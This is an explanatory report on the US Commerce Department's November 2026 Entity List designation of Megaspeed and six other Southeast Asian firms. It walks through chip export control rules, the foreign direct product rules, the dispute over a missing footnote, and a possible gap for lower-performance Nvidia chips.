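# The US Entity List designation of Megaspeed and six other companies, November 2026

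## The listing in brief and how US chip export controls work

On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out computing on Nvidia chips, to its Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a special licence. The same rule added six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The department cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Diversion means sending a controlled item to a user or use other than the one authorised. The department did not say that any diversion had happened. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and Bot Mutiny found no report of criminal charges against it. ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*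 (2026) reports that the listing came hours after Nvidia's board brought Jensen Huang back as chief executive. According to the same article, he had resigned less than two weeks earlier after admitting to extramarital affairs, including one with a former Megaspeed executive.

### AI chips and the reasons for restricting them

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that carries out many simple calculations at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on screens, but the chips also suit the arithmetic in AI models. Developers now train and run large models on thousands of GPUs wired together. Nvidia, a Californian company, is the best-known supplier. Anyone who wants to build a leading model has to own such chips or rent time on someone else's. For years, US export rules treated owning and renting very differently.

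US officials restrict chip sales to China mainly on military grounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, explained its concerns in a rule on data centres, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*. It listed electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and mass surveillance as uses that worried it, and cited a February 2024 US intelligence assessment that China was pursuing AI for mass surveillance and "intelligent weapons platforms". The controls also reach well beyond military buyers. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes them as an effort to limit the computing that Chinese companies can get for frontier models, whether for military or civilian purposes. It is hard to restrict only military uses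 because the same GPU can serve a chatbot or a weapons programme.

Huang has argued against this policy for years. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The government has two competing aims. BIS said in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that it wants American technology adopted around the world and also wants sensitive technology kept from uses that threaten national security. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the current administration's term for AI.) These two aims help explain much of the back-and-forth in policy since 2022.

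### When a sale needs a licence

BIS gets its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It issues the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting goods, software and technology with civilian and military uses, and handles licence applications under them. It also sends agents abroad for end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that exported items are located and used as the buyer declared.

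The EAR cover three kinds of movement: exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export takes an item out of the United States, as when a US supplier ships servers to a company in Singapore. A reexport takes the item from one foreign country to another, as when that company sends the servers on to Shenzhen. An in-country transfer changes the item's user or use within a single foreign country, as when the company sells the servers to another firm in Singapore. The Singapore company needs any licence the EAR require even if it has no office, staff or bank account in the United States, because US jurisdiction depends on the item, not the seller. Items covered in this way are called "subject to the EAR". Many chips made outside the United States are also subject to the EAR, under what BIS calls foreign direct product rules.

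Most trade needs no licence. Some sales need one because of the item and its destination. BIS classifies controlled items by their technical properties, and an advanced chip bound for China needs a licence whoever the customer is. Other sales need one because of who the buyer is or what the buyer intends to do. The Entity List is a control of this second kind, so a supplier may need a licence to sell a listed company something it could freely sell to another company in the same country.

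Both reasons can apply to one sale, and with Megaspeed they did. A new BIS rule, the November interim rule, took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster explain that it requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, except to certain buyers with US headquarters or a US parent. So by the time of the listing, Megaspeed's suppliers already needed a licence for such chips because of where the company is. The listing added a requirement specific to Megaspeed that covers all items subject to the EAR. It comes with a presumption of denial, meaning that BIS refuses a licence unless there is strong reason to grant it.

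### The Entity List and its legal standard

US officials can list a company without proving that it broke the law, and a foreign company can be listed even if it has broken no US law. BIS described the test in the background to a November 2024 rule that added 40 organisations. There must be "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that an organisation has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. Before a listing, no judge reviews the evidence and the company has no right to comment.

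It matters whether officials cite past conduct, present conduct or risk, because they are sometimes willing to accuse companies publicly of specific acts. In the same 2024 rule, they listed the Indian company Agrim Aviation because it "has diverted or attempted to divert" US goods to Russia, and the Singapore company TechCamel because it had supplied US-origin aircraft parts to Russia without authorisation. For Megaspeed and the other six companies, they relied on risk. This does not clear the seven, since BIS may hold evidence that it has chosen not to publish, but the listing is not an official finding that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

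The End-User Review Committee decides which companies are on the Entity List. The Commerce Department chairs the committee, which also includes representatives of the State, Defense and Energy Departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one or change its entry, so a single department can keep a company on the list indefinitely.

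BIS has used the list against both developers and middlemen. In one earlier round, which it announced in *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities*, it named 12 organisations, 11 listed under China and one under Taiwan, for developing advanced AI, supercomputers and AI chips for users with close ties to China's military industry. The Russian cases of 2024 mostly concerned middlemen, and the worry about diversion through Megaspeed resembles those cases more closely.

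### US chip controls on China from 2022 to 2026

The restrictions began on 7 October 2022, when BIS released *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It introduced licence requirements for advanced computing chips and computers that contain them, and controls on supercomputing and chipmaking in China. For 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, it also widened the range of foreign-made items that need a licence.

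A year later BIS revised the controls in a second rule under the same main title (2023). Since 17 November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the chips go to a subsidiary in a Southeast Asian country such as Malaysia. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need beside the processor.

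In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and a new control on the weights of some AI models, the numbers that a model learns in training. Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. But the rule had also moved the 2023 requirement on Chinese-owned subsidiaries to a different part of the regulations, so exporters were unsure for a year whether that requirement had lapsed too. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance saying that the requirement had been in force all along. The lawyers Wise, Leonard and Young summarise the guidance in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered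 Entities* (2026).

In the meantime the administration had loosened the policy on sales into China itself. Until January 2026 BIS reviewed applications to sell advanced chips there under a presumption of denial. With *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), effective 15 January, it moved to case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. The conditions are demanding:

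- The exporter must certify that US customers will face no delays, and that production for China will not use up factory capacity needed for them.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company ships to customers in the United States.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list any remote users from China and several other countries.

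The easing applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Reexports of the same H200 from a third country to China still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting an H200 in Shanghai than in Singapore. The rule may work this way partly because sending the chips through the United States let the government collect a 25% tariff on them, as Technopolis News reports.

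The opening is mostly theoretical for now. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, but on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The presumption of denial still applies to chips more powerful than the H200.

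### Smuggled chips and rented computing

Chinese users who want restricted chips have had two main ways around these limits, and public discussion of Megaspeed often runs them together.

One is physical smuggling, in which a company outside China orders chips and names itself, or a local data centre, as the final user. Somebody later moves the chips, or whole servers, to China, perhaps through several intermediaries, so the original supplier may never learn where they went. In its 2024 rule, BIS described similar conduct in the Russian trade, accusing a group of companies in Turkey and Malaysia of diverting US goods and of "dilatory, evasive, or misleading behavior" when agents tried to check on them. Shipping advanced chips to China without a licence has been unlawful since October 2022, whether or not the person who ships them is American. US authorities have been investigating since 2024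 whether Megaspeed diverted AI chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The company says it complies with US export controls.

The other way is to rent chips that stay in a data centre in, for example, Malaysia. A customer in China sends data and programs over the internet and gets back the results, which may include a fully trained model. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity this way is not subject to the EAR, and it confirmed that position in 2014. US export controls therefore did not stop data centres from serving Chinese customers remotely, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

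Under the interpretation that BIS had published, renting was lawful before November 2026. But in the November interim rule BIS also made claims about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access, and Morrison Foerster call those claims "significant but contestable". An operator that relied on the old opinions probably has a good argument, but cannot be certain that BIS will accept it.

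From late 2023, a supplier needed a licence to sell advanced Nvidia chips to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, but the Chinese company could still rent the same chips in Malaysia from a company with no Chinese parent. If the company renting out the chips had a Chinese ultimate parent, the supplier had needed a licence to sell to it, even if the chips never left their declared location. This is why US investigators have looked into who owns Megaspeed as well as where its chips are.

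The November interim rule closes part of the gap. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent. The new control does not cover rentals below that amount.

Smuggling and renting also leave different evidence. An inspector can discover that chips are missing by counting those in a data centre, but the visit reveals very little about who is using the chips that are there. Finding that out requires checking contracts, payments and access records. A report that a Chinese company trained a model on Nvidia hardware is equally consistent with smuggling and an ordinary cloud contract, unless it also establishes where the hardware was.

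## What the Entity List rule requires

BIS listed the seven companies in Federal Register document 2026-23999. It filed the document for public inspection at 4:15 pm Washington time on 23 November, when the listing took effect, and published it on 25 November, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun), *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに* (2026). This is a final rule, though some reports call it interim, probably because they confuse it with the separate November interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An interim final rule binds exporters at once, but the agency invites comments, in this case for 60 days, and may then revise it.

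### The stated ground

BIS gave the same reason for all seven listings. According to the rule, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, there was a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting "advanced computing commodities to unauthorized end uses or end users". The wording follows the legal test for a listing almost exactly. The phrase "being or becoming involved" leaves open whether officials think diversion was already under way.

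In the same document, BIS wrote that the US government had concluded that the companies were "acting contrary to the national security or foreign policy interests" of the United States, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). BIS routinely uses that phrase in its listing rules. It adds no accusation to the stated ground, because a significant risk of involvement is enough to support it under the test.

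BIS published very little else about its reasons. It did not describe any case of diversion, name any recipient, or explain how the seven companies are related. Liang reports that Apex Enterprise Solutions, one of the three Singapore companies, belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, but BIS did not mention this.

### What now needs a licence

The listing is legally a licence requirement that covers far more than semiconductors, although press reports often describe it as a ban on chips. Revell (2026), for example, wrote in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* that it bars Megaspeed from US-made semiconductors. Each of the seven entries requires a licence "for all items subject to the EAR". These include cables, cooling equipment, spare parts and ordinary office software, most of which a US company could have sent to Singapore the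 week before without seeking permission. They also include technology, such as an unpublished technical manual sent by email. How far the requirement reaches chips made outside the United States is harder to determine, because BIS left out a footnote that it has attached to some other entries.

The requirement applies whenever a listed company is a party to the transaction. The EAR count the purchaser, any intermediate consignee (such as a freight agent that receives the goods in transit), the final consignee and the end user as parties. A supplier therefore needs a licence for goods meant for Megaspeed even if an unlisted trading company orders and pays for them.

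BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial. It noted in a 2025 press release that exporters "can always apply", but Megaspeed's suppliers are unlikely to get approval.

The listing also removes most licence exceptions, which are provisions of the EAR that let exporters ship certain controlled items without applying for a licence if they meet set conditions. One exception covers one-for-one replacement of faulty parts in equipment that the exporter shipped lawfully. A company that runs thousands of GPUs constantly needs replacement parts, so losing such exceptions could hurt it even if it buys no more servers.

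Unlike some Treasury sanctions, the Entity List does not freeze a company's bank accounts. It also does not forbid Americans to buy from the company or collect a debt from it. But BIS considers that "transactions of any nature with listed entities carry a red flag" (quoted in Liang), meaning a warning sign that a supplier has to look into before going ahead. Many banks and suppliers will prefer to end the relationship, so the listing will probably restrict the company's business more than the law requires.

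BIS can fine a supplier that breaks the rule up to twice the value of the sale, even if the supplier acted in good faith. A wilful violation is a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison.

### Goods already on their way

BIS made a short-lived allowance for shipments in transit. A supplier may complete a delivery under the old terms if it meets three conditions, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun explain:

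- The goods could previously go without a licence, or under a licence exception, and only this rule took that permission away.
- On 23 November they were already aboard a carrier on the way to a port of export, reexport or transfer, under an actual order.
- The supplier completes the export, reexport or transfer by 23 December 2026.

BIS has used much the same clause in earlier listings. *Exports Restricted to Eight More Entities*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes one such listing. The allowance usually makes no difference for advanced chips, because the November interim rule had already ended most licence-free shipments of those chips to the three countries where Megaspeed and the other listed companies are based. It mainly helps shipments of ordinary goods.

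### How the committee decides

The End-User Review Committee votes under the procedures in BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*. Any department on the committee can propose a change. A department that loses the vote can appeal to more senior interagency bodies and ultimately to the President. The committee reviews the whole list every year, so in principle it will look at Megaspeed's entry again even if the company does nothing.

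The Export Control Reform Act allows the committee to act without warning. Federal agencies normally have to publish a draft rule, take comments and delay the effective date, but the Act exempts export control rules from all three steps. Without the exemption, a company could learn of its listing two months ahead and use the time to stock up.

BIS added 82 organisations to the Entity List in March 2025, 32 in September and 29 in October, and then none in the first half of 2026, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). Nihon Jiji Shimbun found only two Entity List rules issued later in the year, on 24 August, and both shortened the list. Megaspeed and the other six companies were therefore the first additions in about 13 months.

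### Getting off the list

Listed companies have had an explicit right to ask for removal since August 2008. A company writes to the committee's chair at the Commerce Department, explaining why its entry should be removed or changed, for instance to correct an address or narrow the range of items. The committee must vote unanimously to make any change, and a Commerce official sends the decision in writing. BIS estimates that preparing a request takes 15 hours, which looks low for a company that would have to account for its ownership, its customers and billions of dollars of hardware.

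Megaspeed has begun work that could support a request, whether or not it plans to make one. Liang reports that on 12 November, before the listing, the company said it had hired a US law firm to count its GPUs and check its compliance with export controls. A credible count would help with the question of missing chips, but it would be less useful if the committee is concerned about who owns Megaspeed or who its customers are. Companies are sometimes removed from the list, as a Turkish company was by one of the August rules.

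Going to court is harder, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions like this one from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies usually ask US courts to overturn an agency's decision as unreasonable or unsupported by evidence. The main remaining arguments are that BIS exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, and a foreign company without property or operations in the United States may not be able to make the constitutional argument. According to CNBC, as cited by Bot Mutiny, Alibaba has said that it will pursue all legal avenues and that Apex never diverted advanced chips subject to US restrictions.

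The textile maker Changji Esquel made the first argument after BIS listed it in 2020 over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang. It told the courts that the Act did not allow listings on human rights grounds. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing because it thought the company was unlikely to win. Apex or Megaspeed would have a weaker case, since preventing the diversion of advanced chips is plainly within the Act's purposes.

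### Why BIS named each affiliate

The Entity List has traditionally covered only the companies named on it, not their unlisted affiliates, as the law firm Linklaters explains in *Commerce Department Enhances Entity List Restrictions*. If BIS had listed Megaspeed International alone, a supplier could have kept shipping ordinary goods to its Malaysian subsidiaries for their own use. BIS therefore wrote separate entries for Megaspeed's parent, Swiftdata, and for the subsidiaries MSFusion, Speedmatrix, PT Megaspeed International and Megaspeed (Thailand).

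For six weeks from 29 September 2025, BIS's Affiliates Rule automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies. BIS added the shares of listed owners together, so if Swiftdata held 30 percent of a new company and MSFusion held 20 percent, the rule would have covered it.

The United States then agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule as part of a trade deal with China announced on 1 November 2025, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but days earlier BIS extended it to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). So when the committee listed Megaspeed two weeks later, it could not rely on ownership to extend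 the listing to the rest of the group.

If the Affiliates Rule returns in January, little will change for the seven companies, because each already has its own entry. The rule would mainly affect companies that BIS has not named, including any that the group sets up from now on. For example, the listing does not currently require a licence for US goods that a new subsidiary in Japan buys for its own business. Under the Affiliates Rule, that subsidiary would face the same restrictions as its parent from the day it was created.

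The rule does not restrict a company because its subsidiary is listed, so Apex's entry would not restrict Alibaba. The 50 percent test depends on ownership, not control. *Commerce Extends US Export Control Restrictions* (2025), by the law firm Dorsey, notes that officials treat control only as a warning sign. If a listed company owned 49 percent of another firm and appointed its whole board, the rule would not automatically restrict that firm.

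Suppliers can currently compare a customer's name and address with a published list, but the Affiliates Rule would require them to do comprehensive ownership analyses (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025, *New BIS Rule Expands Export Restrictions to Entities 50% Owned by Parties*). If a supplier knew that a customer had a shareholder on the list but not how large the stake was, it would have to find out or apply for a licence. Finding out is difficult where company registers are closed or out of date.

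### A server order on 24 November

Suppose a supplier in California has an order from Megaspeed International in Singapore for 50 servers with advanced Nvidia chips, plus racks and cables. On the morning of 24 November, the whole order is still in the supplier's warehouse.

1. The supplier compares every party to the sale with the Entity List, including aliases and addresses. One match is enough. An order in the name of 7Road International would match too, because BIS lists this former name of Megaspeed as an alias.

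2. It holds the shipment and checks the transit allowance. Goods in a warehouse on 23 November do not qualify. If they had been on a truck to the airport that day, the supplier could have sent the racks and cables on, provided that it completed the export by 23 December. It would still have needed a licence for the servers, because of the chips inside them.

3. It works out which licence requirements apply. Everything that leaves the United States is subject to the EAR, so the listing covers the whole order, down to the cables. The servers also need a licence because of their destination. If the supplier knows that they will go into a data centre that rents large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, the new control on remote access applies as well. With Apex as the buyer, there would be yet another requirement, because BIS requires a licence for advanced chips going to companies with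 a Chinese parent.

4. It applies for a licence or cancels the order. BIS puts the time needed to fill in an application at 29.7 minutes. The supplier may not ship while it waits, and the answer will almost certainly be no. BIS reviews advanced chips for Singapore case by case under the November interim rule, but that does not help here, since an application has to pass every review policy that applies to it. *Part 744* of the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, sets out this principle for controls based on the user or the use.

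5. If it cancels, it takes care over where the servers go next. It can sell them to another customer, subject to whatever licence that sale needs. But if an unlisted company in Singapore suddenly offers to take all 50, the supplier has to ask who will use them. Should it learn that the answer is Megaspeed, it is back at the first step.

A server maker in Taiwan would follow the same steps, but would first have to determine whether its servers are subject to the EAR.

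## The missing footnote and lower-performance chips

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and server makers in Asia often ship directly to the customer. An Entity List entry covers only items subject to the EAR, so the listing can cut Megaspeed off from Nvidia hardware only if those rules apply to a server that goes from Taiwan to Singapore or Malaysia without entering the United States.

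Within hours of the listing, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, wrote on X that the rule "has ZERO effect!", according to Raw Story's *'Zero effect!' Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown* (2026). BIS rejected this. BIS is almost certainly right about Nvidia's advanced chips, but McGuire had noticed a real omission that leaves a gap for less powerful chips.

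### How a chip made in Taiwan becomes subject to the EAR

Any item is subject to the EAR while it is in the United States and when it leaves. If a distributor in California imports GPUs from Taiwan and sends them on to Singapore, the listing covers them however they were made. Items of US origin stay subject to the EAR wherever they go. TSMC has made some wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona since October 2025, so McGuire's statement that all of Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan is slightly too strong, though most do.

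A foreign-made product is also subject to the EAR if it contains enough US content. The usual threshold is 25 percent of the product's value, or 10 percent for Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, as Hamamoto (2026) explains in *Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) Explained*. Only controlled content counts, meaning parts that would need a licence if a US supplier sent them to the same country. US-made cables or power supplies in a server bound for Malaysia do not count. Neither does Nvidia's design work in California, because the test covers parts and bundled software. The main components of a typical Nvidia GPU are a processor from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, so a finished chip probably falls well short of 25 percent.

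The foreign direct product rules depend instead on how an item is made. A product can qualify if it is the direct result of certain US technology or software, or if the factory that made it, or major equipment in that factory, is itself the direct result of such technology. TSMC's factories rely on machines from US companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, so practically everything they produce meets this condition. A chip can meet it without containing any US parts. Hamamoto points out that even a Japanese machine can bring a factory's output under the rules if its maker used the specified US technology to build it.

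A server maker in Taiwan may not know how its suppliers made their components. It can ask them to certify that an item would be subject to the EAR if the destination or buyer falls within one of the rules. BIS publishes a model form in the EAR but does not require its use, according to *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*.

Besides US-linked production, each foreign direct product rule sets conditions on the product, its destination or its buyer. Without these conditions, most of the world's electronics would be subject to the EAR. The two rules that matter for Megaspeed are the advanced computing rule in section 734.9(h) and the footnote 4 rule in section 734.9(e)(2).

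### The advanced computing rule

Section 734.9(h) covers only advanced chips and closely related items. BIS classifies the chips under product code 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. The section also covers the technology for making advanced chips and computers, and some items in other categories, such as encryption hardware, that exceed the same performance thresholds.

BIS has twice expanded the destinations the rule covers. In October 2022 the rule applied to items bound for China and Macau. From November 2023 it applied to several groups of countries that raise security concerns, and to companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand were outside those groups. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule changed the scope to "any location worldwide", and Hamamoto found that wording still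 in force in October 2026.

Morrison Foerster notes that the November interim rule rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the worldwide scope of section 734.9(h). An advanced chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan therefore remains subject to the EAR wherever it is shipped.

Being subject to the EAR does not by itself mean that a sale needs a licence. According to Hamamoto, BIS said in a July 2026 rule on the United Arab Emirates that it was enforcing the licence requirement for advanced chips only for the older groups of countries and for companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Suppliers could reasonably have wondered then how seriously to take the worldwide wording. They have much less reason for doubt now that BIS has decided to keep that wording while removing most of the rule that introduced it.

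### What footnote 4 would have added

Section 734.9(e)(2), the footnote 4 rule, starts from almost the same list of US technology. In BIS's summary table, *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024), the two lists differ by one code, for software related to advanced computers. But the footnote 4 rule covers any product, however weak or ordinary, if its production has the necessary link to US technology.

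This rule has no list of destinations. It applies when the supplier knows either that a company with footnote 4 on its Entity List entry is a party to the transaction or that the product will go into equipment that such a company has ordered. If Megaspeed's entry had carried the footnote, a South Korean memory maker would have needed a licence to supply chips for a server that it knew Megaspeed had ordered, even if it sold them to an unlisted server maker.

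Footnote 1, which BIS uses mainly for companies in the Huawei group, works in a similar way. In 2023 the US company Seagate agreed to pay $300 million under that rule over sales of hard disk drives to Huawei. The rules can therefore cover even ordinary products once a listed company has one of these footnotes.

BIS first used footnote 4 in October 2022, for 28 Chinese organisations. It later used the footnote in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), which took effect on 16 January 2025 and added 16 companies, 14 under China and two under Singapore. Most of them were part of the Chinese chip designer Sophgo. Each entry requires a licence "for all items subject to the EAR", then refers to section 734.9(e)(2) and ends with a superscript 4. Under the footnote at the bottom of the table, those items include foreign-made products under section 734.9(e)(2) for these companies.

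The seven entries of November 2026 have the same licence requirement and presumption of denial, but not the footnote. The companies' location cannot explain why it is missing, because both Singapore companies in the Sophgo rule received the footnote.

The reason for the listing might explain why Megaspeed did not receive the footnote. BIS gave the Sophgo companies the footnote for supporting the development of advanced chips that further China's weapons and surveillance programmes. Megaspeed buys chips and rents out computing, and BIS listed it over a risk of diversion. McGuire disputes that this distinction is normal. He wrote that every other Chinese company Commerce had listed over its access to AI chips had received the footnote.

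### Which chips are above the thresholds

Whether the omission matters for a particular chip depends on whether BIS counts the chip as advanced. The main measure is total processing performance:

Total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can theoretically carry out each second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and these operations make up most of the arithmetic in an AI model. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Manufacturers' speed figures usually include this doubling already, so in practice the calculation is the published number of operations per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each input. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

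BIS also uses performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip's processor in square millimetres. Only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area. Without this measure, a company could split one powerful processor into several small ones that each stay under the limit.

A data centre chip falls under product code 3A090 if it meets any one of these conditions:

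- Total processing performance of at least 4,800.
- Total processing performance of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.
- Total processing performance of at least 2,400 but below 4,800, and a performance density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92.
- Total processing performance of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92.

Chips designed and marketed for other uses, such as gaming, fall under the code only if they reach 4,800.

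Nvidia's H100, a data centre GPU that it launched in 2022, is far above the thresholds. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers after BIS tightened the thresholds in October 2023. The calculation below uses Nvidia's published speeds for 8-bit operations:

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second (trillions) | 1,979 | 296 |
| Bit length | 8 | 8 |
| Total processing performance | 15,832 | 2,368 |
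| Processor area (mm²) | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Falls under 3A090? | Yes | No |

Nvidia also advertises a speed of almost 4,000 trillion operations per second for the H100. The chip can reach that speed only when it can skip many zeros in the data, a shortcut that the export rules do not count. Using 16-bit operations gives nearly the same totals, because the speeds halve when the bit length doubles.

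The H20 is 32 points below the 2,400 limit. If it were 1.4 percent faster, it would be an advanced chip under the rules.

A "lower-performance" chip such as the H20 can compete with the H100 for some of the work of running trained models, where memory speed is often the bottleneck. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and can read about 4 terabytes of data from it each second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes for the H100. It is a poor choice for training a large model because it does less than a sixth as much arithmetic per second as the H100.

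### Testing McGuire's claim against the regulation

McGuire reasoned that Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan and that BIS had not applied the foreign direct product rule to Megaspeed or its subsidiaries. He concluded that the listing "does not ban the shipment of Nvidia chips to Megaspeed". This overlooks section 734.9(h), which already makes an H100 from Taiwan subject to the EAR. An entry for "all items subject to the EAR" therefore includes it without a footnote.

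The best legal reply in support of McGuire's view is probably that section 734.9(h) serves only the country-based controls, since it refers readers to section 742.6, where BIS sets out those controls, and does not mention the Entity List. But under the introduction to section 734.9, once an item is subject to the EAR, the exporter must separately determine which licence requirements apply, based on the item's classification, destination, end use and end user. The Entity List is an end-user control. The wording of footnote 4 also supports this reading. It states that items subject to the EAR *include* those covered by section 734.9(e)(2), which adds a category of foreign-made items without suggesting that others are exempt.

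McGuire's position is also in tension with his acknowledgment that the new country-wide controls "already impose a license requirement" on chip exports to Malaysia. Those controls can apply to a GPU sent from Taiwan only if the GPU is subject to the EAR. If section 734.9(h) makes the GPU subject to the EAR for the country-wide controls, it is hard to see why that would change when the buyer is on the Entity List.

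McGuire's case would have been much stronger two years earlier. Under the text in force until January 2025, an H100 shipped from Taiwan to a Singapore company was not subject to the EAR under section 734.9(h) unless the company had its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Listing such a company without footnote 4 would have left most of its supply of Nvidia chips unrestricted.

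### Testing the BIS reply

BIS spokesperson Thomas Wackman answered that "it is now unlawful to export any advanced SI chips to Megaspeed", including chips made outside the United States. A Commerce official added that the listing did not need its own provision on foreign-made products because existing regulations cover advanced computing. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* reports both statements.

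The official's explanation matches the regulation. Wackman's statement is also right in substance, although exporting the chips is unlawful only without a licence and only if the chips have the production link to US technology. In theory, a company could make an advanced chip without any of the specified US technology, software or equipment, and section 734.9(h) would not cover it, but Nvidia's chips clearly have the link.

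But the reply is limited to *advanced* chips. The article paraphrases the official as saying that existing rules put all AI chips shipped abroad under BIS jurisdiction. If the official meant that literally, the claim is too broad, because the H20 is an AI chip by any ordinary definition and section 734.9(h) does not cover it.

The reply also implies that the listing depends on a separate rule, the November interim rule, which is open for comment until 19 January 2027 and which BIS may still revise. If BIS returned section 734.9(h) to its 2023 scope, the Megaspeed entry would lose much of its effect on advanced chips from Taiwan, even if the entry itself stayed the same. Footnote 4 would have protected the entry against such a change.

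McGuire suggested that either Commerce omitted the footnote through a drafting error or somebody weakened the listing on purpose. He said he did not know why Commerce would weaken it deliberately. The official's comment suggests that BIS may instead have thought the footnote was redundant, which it currently is for advanced chips.

### The gap for lower-performance chips

*US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Shilov, 2026), published by Tom's Hardware, identified a possible problem only for chips below the thresholds. This view is narrower than McGuire's and fits the regulation much better.

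Suppose a server maker in Taiwan wants to send H20 servers to Megaspeed in Malaysia. The servers have never been in the United States, and they probably contain too little controlled US content to meet the 25 percent test. Section 734.9(h) does not apply because the H20 is not an advanced chip, and section 734.9(e)(2) does not apply because Megaspeed's entry lacks footnote 4. The servers are therefore probably not subject to the EAR, in which case the listing does not affect the sale.

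The listing would apply if the same servers were shipped from California. The table compares the licences a supplier would need to sell to Megaspeed in Malaysia, assuming that Megaspeed has no Chinese parent and the servers stay where they are.

| Servers | As BIS wrote the listing | On McGuire's reading | With footnote 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, from the US | Licence under the listing and the country rule | Same | Same |
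| H100, from Taiwan | Licence under the listing and the country rule | Licence under the country rule only | Licence under the listing and the country rule |
| H20, from the US | Licence under the listing | Same | Same |
| H20, from Taiwan | Probably no licence | No licence | Licence under the listing |

The H20 sale from Taiwan also appears to fall outside other controls. BIS presumes that certain logic chips made with advanced processes fall under 3A090, but Nvidia is on its list of approved designers, so Nvidia's own classification of a chip can overcome the presumption. According to Morrison Foerster, the November interim rule made this harder only for some designers who are not on the list. The control on high-bandwidth memory does not cover memory that a manufacturer has already packaged with a processor.

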